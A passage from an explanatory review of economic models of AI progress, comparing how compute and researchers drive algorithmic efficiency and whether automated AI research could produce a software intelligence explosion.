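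ε · [1 + λ/(1 − φ)] · g_C

Everything in front of g_C is constant in the model. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon.

To apply this, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, which the news outlet The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this scenario, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past compute trend continues. For one-month tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative. They also take q as given, assuming that operations per dollar keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate.

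They tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but share training methods. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. If the flattening is real, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. The result supports the assumption that ε is constant, but it doesn't show whether compute or people produce algorithmic progress, because the algorithms within each family hardly vary. The forecast also depends on compute and time horizons both having grown at steady rates. If growth in time horizons sped up without a matching rise in compute growth, something else must have contributed.

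In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labour as a second input, with σ = 1. They use a labour weight of about 0.67 from earlier work on OpenAI and assume its staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. In this version, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the model without labour.

Labour's role looks very small for an input with two-thirds of the weight, partly because extra training compute lengthens the time horizon directly, whatever happens in research. Including labour makes much more difference to algorithmic progress alone. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, halving its growth rate slows algorithmic progress by about 30% under the same parameters, compared with 50% in the compute-only model. The 45% figure is a good reason not to worry much about leaving labour out of a time-horizon forecast, but it is not evidence that researchers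 contribute little to better algorithms. The compute-only model also cannot show what would happen if AI systems did the research, because extra labour, human or artificial, does not affect its result.

### Estimates of compute's weight

Besiroglu and colleagues tried to measure how much compute matters, using papers on computer vision. They collected 151 models for image classification and object detection, published between 2012 and 2021, and used 136 of them in a pooled analysis. For each model, they estimated the compute behind it, the skill of its authors, and its improvement over the baseline models of its time. To measure skill, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal from its authors' records.

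In the pooled data, 1% more compute was associated with a 0.15–0.18% higher rate of improvement, and 1% more human capital with a 0.28–0.30% higher rate. These figures correspond to a β of about 0.35 and a λ a little below one half. Across all their versions, a cost-minimising laboratory would spend 29–44% of its research budget on compute. By comparison, capital equipment accounts for about 3–20% of research spending in the US university science and engineering fields they examined. Their estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1, but the approximation they used is most accurate near 1, so the result is weaker evidence against values far from 1.

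Besiroglu and colleagues then put their estimates into a formula equivalent to λn / (1 − φ − λβ). If all US research became as compute-heavy as computer vision, productivity would grow by 2.1–2.4% a year, compared with an average of 1.2% between 1948 and 2021. The results for image classification alone give 1.6–1.8%, and those for object detection give 3.1–3.9%. These figures differ because the denominator is small, so a modest change in compute's weight has a large effect. All of them assume a growing population.

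A more serious problem is that the compute figures cover only the training of the published model. A bigger model trained for longer usually performs better even if it contains no new idea. Earlier research that Besiroglu and colleagues cite found that compute explained 71% of the variation in performance on ImageNet, the image-classification test they used. Their estimated weight therefore mixes the benefits of scale with algorithmic progress. It also leaves out failed experiments, which are central to the trial-and-error argument.

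In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) derived a lower weight for compute from US industry statistics, rather than by fitting it to AI data. When σ is 1 and markets are competitive, each input's share of income equals its weight. Payroll takes about 80% of value added in scientific research and development services, so they gave labour a weight of 0.8 and compute 0.2. The same calculation for the whole US economy gives capital a weight of 0.45.

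They then tested these weights on up to five decades of data. They measured capital as the total computing power of US computers, allowing for depreciation, and labour as the number of computer systems analysts and computer scientists. Their measures of output included AI papers, AI patents, chess ratings and an index they built from 8,858 combinations of machine-learning tasks and datasets. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing power doubled about every two. A weight of 0.2 on capital fits this ratio, because output then grows at a fifth of the rate of compute if headcount is constant. The model explains 88% of the variation in papers and 93% in patents.

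Such close fits are weaker evidence than they seem, because papers, patents, computers and computer scientists all rose fairly steadily for decades, and steadily rising series tend to fit one another well. The model did less well on measures closer to algorithmic progress, explaining 66% to 79% of the variation in the performance measures. The index of machine-learning tasks doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than papers or patents. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI's share of all computing, which they had assumed to be constant, has grown. Nvidia's revenue, for instance, rose from the equivalent of 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. They also regard 0.2 as an upper bound, since income that doesn't go to labour also pays for things such as energy. But the figure comes from research services of every kind, and AI laboratories may use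 capital quite differently.

Douglas and Verstyuk conclude both that Moore's Law has been the dominant driver of AI progress and that most people underrate the role of researchers. The two claims are compatible because an input's contribution is its weight multiplied by its growth. If compute has a weight of 0.2 and grows by 35% a year, it adds 7 percentage points to output growth. Headcount would have to grow by nearly 9% a year to add as much. Forecasts still depend heavily on the choice of weight. With λ = 1, φ = 0, a constant headcount and a compute price that halves every two years, ideas grow by about 9% a year if compute's weight is 0.2 and about 19% if it is 0.35.

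## The view that researchers and compute limit each other

The headcount and capital views disagree about which research input matters more. Other economists and forecasters think a laboratory needs both researchers and compute, and can't get far by adding only one. They treat the two inputs as complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1.

### Why a laboratory needs both

Nobody can reliably work out on paper whether a change to a training method will help. Someone has to test it, and the test takes compute. Researchers can save compute by designing better tests, but only up to a point, after which progress depends on how many tests the cluster can run. Ideas also get harder to find, so each further gain takes more tests than the one before. A laboratory with a fixed cluster therefore slows down, however many clever people it hires. Tom Davidson gives this account of the problem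 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), though he wrote the essay mainly to argue against it. (Forethought is a research organisation. A software intelligence explosion would be a period in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware.)

People can be the scarce input too. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An AI laboratory with ten times the chips can produce ten times as many results, but researchers still have to interpret them.

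In computer chess, researchers and compute are so closely tied that their contributions are hard to measure separately. Developers propose changes to Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, and then test each one. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* measures research effort by the number of tests, which depends on both how many changes people propose and how much compute is available to test them. The post also warns that a model with researchers as the only input will overstate the case for runaway progress if experiments matter and better software doesn't greatly reduce the compute they need. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are known for this line of argument.

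Erdil and Matthew Barnett develop this view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They note that, among the software fields they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest algorithmic progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They infer that experiments matter, but acknowledge that they can't tell from this match how strongly compute and researchers complement each other. They also note that scientists have automated much of their programming, first with software libraries and then with language models, without dramatically speeding up research. This observation is from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about later tools. It also concerns substitution between research tasks, not between people and experiments. Erdil and Barnett call their evidence low-quality and don't rule out a σ of 1 or more.

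### How high the ceiling is

The formula shows what complements would imply. Hold compute at its starting level of 1 and let cognitive labour, L, grow without limit. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero and research effort approaches

F = β^(1/ρ) = (1/β)^(σ/(1−σ))

With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 raised to the power σ/(1−σ). The exponent is 1 when σ is 0.5, 3 when σ is 0.75 and 5 when σ is 0.83, so the ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1.

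| σ | ρ | Effort with 1,000× cognitive labour | Effort with 100,000× | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | 316 | none |

Davidson uses ρ = −0.2 as his main example and puts the maximum at about 30 times the present pace, close to the 32 in the table. He thinks the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold. It seems to matter sooner, since in the table a thousandfold increase already produces three times as much effort at ρ = 0 as at −0.2.

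With equal weights, the same ceilings apply to unlimited compute with a fixed headcount. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a version for unequal weights. If s is an input's share of costs before it becomes unlimited, the ceiling is (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Suppose a laboratory spends 30% of its research budget on people and 70% on compute, and σ is 0.75. Unlimited researchers would then multiply its effort by 2.9, and unlimited compute would multiply it by 37. An estimate of σ is therefore of limited use without an estimate of the budget shares.

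A ceiling on effort would limit the speed of progress, but algorithms would keep improving. Suppose efficiency has been rising threefold a year, with φ = 0 and λ = 1, and effort jumps to eight times its old level and stays there. Efficiency rises almost tenfold in the first year. Its percentage growth then slows, and after about three years efficiency is no higher than it would have been if the threefold trend had continued.

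### Estimates from other industries

Erdil and Barnett take their value of σ from US manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval estimated 0.7 for labour and capital. They think a value that low would end any acceleration from software alone before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson objects that economists usually make such estimates from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, and that nobody has tested the formula over the many orders of magnitude that an AI forecast needs. He also thinks AI researchers have options that a washing-machine manufacturer lacks, such as running a smaller version of an experiment or stopping it early.

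He also objects that these estimates count workers but ignore how good they are. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one, and their median answer was six times. Even if they are right, this may not change σ. A brilliant researcher may count as several ordinary ones, in which case L rises and the ceiling stays the same. To raise the ceiling, better researchers would have to get more out of each unit of compute. Davidson expects them to, but the survey didn't cover this.

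Erdil and Barnett answer doubts about the manufacturing evidence by arguing that we have no good estimate for AI research, so other industries should shape our starting assumption. Evidence from those industries generally suggests that capital and labor are complements. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that argues for a mean elasticity of substitution of 0.3, and recent work that finds 0.4 to 0.5. They also report that computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers were good substitutes for everything else, their share should have risen as they got cheaper. This evidence is harder to dismiss than evidence from factories, but most business computers don't run research experiments.

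### Changing how research is done

Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods. Davidson uses an explanation that Jones proposed in 2003. When many workers arrive suddenly, there are soon too few machines for them, but over time firms invent production methods that suit the new mix of workers and machines, so σ looks close to 1 over the long run. Similarly, a laboratory that suddenly gained millions of AI researchers might at first leave most of them waiting for experiments, and later find methods that relied more on thought. Davidson thinks fast AI systems might make this change in days or weeks. In principle, they could even do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, although nobody expects this to be practical.

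Jones and Tonetti build a similar adjustment into their model. Firms switch a task from people to machines when machines become the cheaper way to do it, so capital and labour are better substitutes for each other than individual tasks are. But they still set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, and they call the tasks that machines can't yet do well "weak links". Reorganisation helps only with tasks that can move to the plentiful input. If the plentiful input in AI research is thought, how much reorganisation helps depends on whether researchers can learn what an experiment would show without using the compute to run it.

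Davidson answers that researchers can keep improving AI as long as one route to progress needs little compute. They might extrapolate from small experiments, improve the software that surrounds a model, or use models to produce better training data. Each kind of progress may have its own σ, and a laboratory can choose the most favourable. That is a good reason to expect a higher σ than in a factory, where every washing machine needs a motor. But the routes that need little compute still require some testing, and progress along one of them could run out long before the laboratory has enough compute for the others.

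### The company with an abacus

Some critics reject low values of σ because of what the formula seems to imply about the past. If an AI company had today's staff but only one person with an abacus to do its computing, forecasters who assumed equal weights and a σ of 0.7 would reach the absurd conclusion that modern chips could speed up its research at most fivefold. For a company with today's chips and a single slow researcher, they would reach the equally absurd conclusion that hiring could speed up research at most fivefold.

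The reply is that equal weights fit neither company. They describe a laboratory where a little more of either input would be about equally useful. Davidson defends them for today's laboratories because these pay very high salaries for talent while their researchers keep asking for more compute. In a laboratory with only an abacus, compute would be nearly the only input that mattered. If we start from today's balance and cut compute to the abacus level, the formula gives almost no progress, which is the sensible result.

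The history of AI is harder to reconcile with low values of σ. One critic roughly estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, while research labour grew by three or four. Compute per researcher therefore rose at least 10,000-fold. If the two inputs have equal weight now and ρ is −0.4 (a σ of about 0.7), doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have raised research effort by less than 2%. That is hard to believe, because a few people's ideas transformed the field in that period. At ρ = −0.2, the same doubling would have raised effort by about 9%, which is low but less implausible. Davidson accepted this argument against the simple formula and said it moved him further towards values of ρ above −0.2.

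Defenders of a low σ can define the scarce input as the number of experiments close to frontier size, such as those that use 1% of the compute of the largest training run, rather than as total compute. The largest training runs have grown at least as fast as laboratories' total compute, so the number of such experiments that laboratories can run has barely risen and may have fallen. Under this definition, the ratio between the two inputs has changed much less, and the history is compatible with a σ of 0.7. Davidson objects that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed as they became scarcer. However, the growing number of researchers may have hidden some of that slowdown.

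Davidson considers another thought experiment the best argument against the near-frontier version, although he doesn't think it is decisive. In it, a company has OpenAI's resources, but its researchers think ten times more slowly and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median. This company would presumably make much slower progress, perhaps ten times slower. It would be odd if an equally large step up from OpenAI's present staff achieved almost nothing. Someone who believes in a low ceiling has to say that the slow company has more compute than it can use, and that the returns to better thinking happen to fade just above the present human level.

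### Better algorithms also make experiments cheaper

The ceilings in the table assume that a fixed cluster can run only a fixed number of experiments. But when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given ability. If AI systems are doing the research, the same chips can also run twice as many of them. Both inputs then rise with A:

Ȧ = θ · A^φ · F(A·K, A·L)^λ = θ · A^(φ+λ) · F(K, L)^λ

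The second step works because doubling both inputs doubles F, whatever σ is. Progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips if φ + λ is above 1, even if people and experiments are very poor substitutes for each other. In this case, σ affects how fast progress starts but not whether it accelerates.

The result depends on the compute needed per experiment falling as fast as algorithms improve. Suppose instead that the number of experiments rises as A^a, where a is below 1, while cognitive labour still rises in proportion to A. If σ is below 1, effort eventually grows only as fast as the number of experiments, so acceleration requires φ + λa to be above 1. The table shows this condition for λ = 1.

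| What a doubling of algorithmic efficiency does to the number of experiments | φ needed for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Doubles it (a = 1) | above 0 |
| Raises it by 41% (a = 0.5) | above 0.5 |
| Leaves it unchanged (a = 0) | above 1 |

The bottom row is the original bottleneck objection, in which, as Whitfill and Wu describe it, the process fizzles out for lack of research compute. A φ above 1 would mean that ideas get easier to find, so a fixed human workforce could produce accelerating growth by itself. Jones's evidence makes this very unlikely. The top row requires only a φ above 0, and the history of Moore's Law suggests a value of about 0.8.

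There are two reasons to doubt the top row. First, experiments mostly train models, whereas AI researchers would mostly use trained ones, and efficiency in training and in use may improve at different rates. Second, the result depends on how large experiments must be to be informative. If only near-frontier experiments are informative, and the laboratory uses every efficiency gain to build a more capable frontier model, its test models have to become more capable too. The number of useful experiments then doesn't change, and a is 0. A laboratory could avoid this, at least for a while, by keeping its frontier model's capability fixed and running more and more experiments at that level.

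### A Jones-style equation instead

Critics of the constant-elasticity formula have a broader complaint as well. It describes how inputs combine at a given moment, whereas the dispute is about feedback over time. One proposed alternative goes back to Jones's equation and adds separate terms for the ways in which past ideas make each input more productive. In the notation used so far, it is

Ȧ = θ · A^φ · (A^a · K)^(λβ) · (A^d · L)^(λ(1−β))

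Here a again measures how much better algorithms stretch the compute used for experiments, and d measures how much they add to the work of AI researchers. If a doubling of efficiency merely allows twice as many copies to run, d is 1. If each copy also becomes a better researcher, d is higher. With the number of chips fixed, progress accelerates when

φ + λ[βa + (1−β)d] > 1

Strength in one input can now make up for weakness in the other. Let φ = 0, λ = 1 and β = 0.5, and suppose experiments continue to need as much compute as before (a = 0). Progress still accelerates if d is above 2, meaning that doubling algorithmic efficiency makes the AI workforce more than four times as productive. With σ below 1, no value of d would be enough.

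Supporters of the equation regard d as probably the most important unknown, because nobody has measured it and other fields offer no precedent. A discovery in crop science, for example, doesn't make crop scientists smarter. Supporters are right that feedback over time deserves more attention than it got in the early exchanges. However, the equation multiplies the inputs together, which is the same as setting σ to 1. This assumes there is no ceiling, so the equation can't show that the bottleneck is absent. A forecaster who wants to allow for both feedback and a bottleneck can put the constant-elasticity function inside the equation, as in the calculation of cheaper experiments.

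### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Davidson is uncertain despite his objections. He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Erdil and Barnett call a software-only acceleration unlikely, and Davidson says he isn't sure he disagrees with that conclusion. A later model, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, includes experimental compute as an input and holds it constant. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive evidence that the returns to AI software research are high enough for acceleration, but describes both the data and the models as poor. It recommends targeted experiments over more estimates of the same kind.

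Some of the disagreement has since shifted from whether compute can replace researchers to whether automated research tasks can replace manual ones. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1, so a shortage of chips puts no ceiling on progress. But it assumes that automated tasks can't make up for manual ones at all. If AI systems do 90% of the work very quickly, the 10% left to people limits the speedup in research labour to tenfold. At 99%, the limit is a hundredfold. Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 is more restrictive, since making machines infinitely productive at 95% of an economy's tasks then raises output only about 3.6-fold.

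## The view that compute can supply the researchers

If an AI model can do research, a laboratory that cannot hire enough researchers may be able to buy chips to run the model instead. Every chip that runs it adds cognitive labour without the laboratory recruiting or training anyone. Capital then enters the idea production function both as experimental compute, which is still K, and as inference compute, which becomes part of L.

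This kind of labour could grow very fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that each year the compute available for inference grows about 2.5-fold and a model of fixed ability becomes about ten times cheaper to run. These trends would let the number of AI systems doing research grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. As evidence of falling costs, the paper cites the $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI charged for GPT-3.5 in late 2022. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04 per million.

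The AI workforce would probably grow less than twenty-five-fold a year. The paper assumes that doubling effective training compute halves the cost of running a model, but a scaling argument in its notes implies that halving the cost takes a fourfold increase. The workforce would then grow about eightfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate, based on the prices of openly available models, that puts the gain from algorithms alone at 3.2-fold a year. Multiplying that by 2.5 also gives about eight. Even this rate would depend partly on laboratories continuing to buy chips.

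### From faster chips to automated research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a simple model of this that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI systems do all the research behind Moore's Law, so each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

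Solomonoff's example ignores the rising difficulty of finding ideas, which growth economists include for good reason. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economic literature on self-improving AI to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who worked out when automation could make growth accelerate. In their approach, machines take over tasks one at a time, and the tasks left to people can hold back everything else. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff offered an early formal model built around compute.

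Several models from 2025 start from the assumption that AI systems can already do all AI research, and predict whether progress would then speed up. The 2026 models from Cunningham and colleagues and from *Efficiency vs Capability* allow for partial automation, which makes them easier to compare with what laboratories do now.

### When progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips

Whitfill and Wu put AI labour into the idea production function and hold everything except algorithms fixed. As algorithms improve, the AI workforce eventually dwarfs the human one, so cognitive labour grows in proportion to A and the function becomes

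Ȧ = θ · A^φ · F(K, A·K_inf/c)^λ

where A·K_inf/c is the number of AI researchers that the laboratory's inference compute can run.

Better algorithms now supply more researchers, who find better algorithms. Such a loop need not lead to acceleration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including those designing the next photocopier, but the effect on photocopiers soon faded. Progress accelerates only if the growth rate Ȧ/A rises as A rises, which requires the exponents on A to add up to more than 1.

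Their sum depends on the elasticity of substitution between experiments and researchers:

- If σ is below 1, research effort approaches its ceiling, so only A^φ is left and the condition is φ > 1.
- If σ is 1, labour has a weight of 1−β, so effort grows as A^(1−β) and the condition is φ + (1−β)λ > 1.
- If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for the fixed supply of experiments. Effort eventually grows as fast as L, and the condition is φ + λ > 1.

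The same values of φ and λ can therefore give opposite results. The table uses φ = 0.5, λ = 0.75 and equal weights for compute and labour.

| σ | Sum of exponents on A | What happens to the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0.5 | eventually falls |
| 1 | 0.875 | falls |
| Above 1 | 1.25 | eventually rises |

If the sum is 1.25, every 16-fold gain in efficiency doubles the growth rate. If efficiency starts out rising threefold a year, the first 16-fold gain takes 1.8 years, compared with 2.5 years at a constant rate. The equation gives infinite efficiency after about 3.6 years.

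Nobody expects efficiency to actually become infinite. Ord points out that equations predicting this treat feedback as instantaneous, whereas a laboratory needs time to find an improvement, build it into a model and put the model to work. He calls this the generation time. If it can't shrink towards zero, efficiency can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. In one of his examples, each cycle adds the square of the current level, so a level that starts at 1 rises to 2 after one cycle, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. The continuous version of the same equation reaches infinity by the end of the first cycle.

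Ord's argument rules out infinite growth but allows growth to keep accelerating for many cycles. The length of each cycle still matters for forecasts. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that training runs can take three months or more. Laboratories can shorten the wait by improving an existing model through post-training, though it is unclear how far this can go.

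### The returns to software research

Researchers often combine φ and λ into the returns to research, r = λ/(1−φ). This is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, and it exceeds 1 exactly when φ + λ > 1. Past growth rates are more informative about r than about φ and λ separately, because different pairs of values can give the same r. For example, φ = 0 with λ = 1 and φ = 0.8 with λ = 0.2 both give r = 1.

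*Efficiency vs Capability* collects several published estimates. The oldest comes from a 2024 study of computer chess by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, and the later ones from Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion and Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 article calling for experiments.

| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
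| Computer vision | Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The chess result suggests that progress would slow down, and the others suggest that it would accelerate, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI and Anthropic staff, calculate from Ho and Whitfill's estimates that if r stayed between about 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

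A shortage of experiments could still prevent acceleration. At σ = 1, acceleration requires r > 1/(1−β), where β is compute's weight. If compute and labour have equal weights, r must be above 2, and none of the central estimates is that high. If compute's weight is 0.3, the threshold falls to about 1.4, and the language-model estimate is above that. An r above 1 is therefore enough only if researchers can replace experiments fairly easily, or if better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need.

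### What a more capable model must add

Cunningham and colleagues avoid assuming that AI systems have replaced every researcher. They ask how much each improvement in AI raises research effort, and whether that is enough to produce a still larger improvement. With compute fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

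They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. From the relationship between training compute and the index, they put the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven index points.

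We don't know how much research effort rises with each index point, but to meet the condition it must rise by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by at least 15%.

To see how close laboratories are, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period, and for the end they use the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported in a survey. That is about 9% per point, compounded, well short of 15%.

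This calculation is very rough. The fourfold gain is for Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points come from a different model. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it covers only engineers' own work, which is just part of research effort. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would imply only 2–4% per point.

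Other changes would have the opposite effect. The 9% is an average, and recent models have probably added more per point than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, above the threshold. The threshold would also be lower if algorithmic progress were faster. If efficiency were growing tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Ho guesses, while research inputs still grew threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%.

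Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the response, using the share of its research budget that a laboratory spends on running AI researchers. Older studies suggest that one index point is worth about as much as 15–30% more AI researchers. If so, the software loop would sustain itself only if AI inference made up at least half of research spending, and at the low end of the range even the whole budget would not be enough. Laboratories don't publish this share, and the studies are out of date, but the calculation shows how far AI labour may have to displace other research inputs.

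### When AI revenue buys more compute

The analysis so far has treated compute as fixed. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop in which better models earn more revenue, which the laboratory spends on more compute. Extra training compute improves the next model directly, while extra compute for experiments and inference helps find better algorithms. The same equations can describe one firm or a whole economy.

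In this version, the strengths of the software and revenue loops add together, so progress can accelerate even if software feedback is weak. Suppose each index point raises research effort by 9%, and the growth of compute responds in proportion to revenue. With the values already used, the loops' combined strength reaches the threshold for acceleration if each point also raises revenue by about 6%, even if the extra money goes only to training. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated this condition from data.

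AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year, but outside investors finance much of their spending, so compute growth depends on investors' expectations as well as revenue. The revenue loop is also slower than the software loop, because a laboratory can deploy a better algorithm much faster than anyone can build a data centre. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026.

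### Tasks that only people can do

A laboratory may have millions of capable AI researchers and still wait for a few people to make decisions. *Efficiency vs Capability* builds this into a model by dividing AI research into many tasks. AI systems can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. If AI labour were unlimited, research effort could rise to no more than

L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

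where L is the number of human researchers. Here σ describes how well one task can make up for another, and the paper's central value is 0.61. With half the tasks automated, the ceiling is about six times what people could do alone. At 90%, it is about 370 times. The ceiling rises partly because people move from automated tasks to the ones that remain.

AI progress can help by making AI labour cheaper on tasks that AI systems can already do, which the paper calls efficiency, and by shrinking the set of human-only tasks, which it calls capability. In this model, sustained acceleration needs both. The human-only tasks eventually limit the rate of progress if AI labour only gets cheaper, and if AI systems only learn new tasks, the laboratory has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour across more of them.

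The efficiency condition requires the cost of AI work to fall faster than research inputs grow. The paper estimates that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year and laboratory staff grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms is 1.07, barely above the required 1.

Estimating capability is harder because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. The paper uses METR's time horizon, treating a task as automated once the horizon exceeds the time a person would need for it. It calculates from the time people took on 96 of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. The capability ratio is 3.45, well above 1, once the horizon growth that comes from extra compute is removed.

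However, METR chose its tasks to test AI models, and they may be a poor guide to how researchers spend their time. The plausible inputs also vary widely. The paper samples 200,000 combinations of them, and progress accelerates in 49%. That figure is not the probability of acceleration, because it depends on the ranges chosen and on the model being right. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the combinations, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about acceleration. The estimates behind that rate range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

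The model leaves out experimental compute, as the paper acknowledges, and including it could easily change the efficiency result. If experimental compute had half the weight in past research effort and grew 3.3-fold a year, like the total stock of AI chips, research inputs would have grown faster than staff. The efficiency ratio would then fall from 1.07 to about 0.9. The model also never reaches full automation, and it treats an AI system with better judgement than any person only as a cheaper worker. Both simplifications could make the model too pessimistic.

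Cunningham and colleagues describe a related limit in the algorithms themselves. AI systems may be good at improving some parts of model training and poor at improving others. If two necessary processes each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one, overall efficiency can at most double. Progress may therefore come in spurts, as AI systems exhaust the gains in one area before they become useful in another.

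### How much AI research AI systems already do

Laboratories now use AI systems for much of their routine research work, but most of the figures on this use come from the laboratories themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it started at 1% or less, and if it started at 0.1%, it reached only 10%. The growth shows that OpenAI finds the work useful, but it doesn't measure how much of the research AI systems do.

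Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that the code merged per engineer each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Both figures likely overstate AI's effect on algorithmic progress, because engineers may write more code for smaller gains as code becomes easier to produce.

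A broader measure covers 378 categories of Anthropic's research and development work, weighted by the staff time spent on each. By this measure, the share of work that Claude "leads", with people supervising only at a high level, rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic has not published the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check these figures.

If AI systems could do only that 26%, the formula from *Efficiency vs Capability* would cap research effort at about 2.2 times what people could achieve alone, even with unlimited AI labour. Claude also assists with work it doesn't lead, so the limit may be higher. The paper's central values imply that the human-only share of work should shrink by about 70% in half a year, whereas at Anthropic the share that Claude doesn't lead shrank by about 25% over roughly that time. Anthropic's measure may be stricter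 than the paper's, but if it is the better guide, the capability ratio of 3.45 is much too high and the true value could be slightly below 1.

Evidence on individual tasks is mixed. An automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Anthropic compared how well Claude and human researchers chose the next step in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, versus 50% for models released in 2025. If this result holds outside Anthropic's test, AI systems are beginning to supply some of the judgement that proponents of the headcount view consider scarce.

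Developers' own reports show that AI systems do best on tasks with a clear score. The systems generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

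## Whole economies in which capital outgrew population

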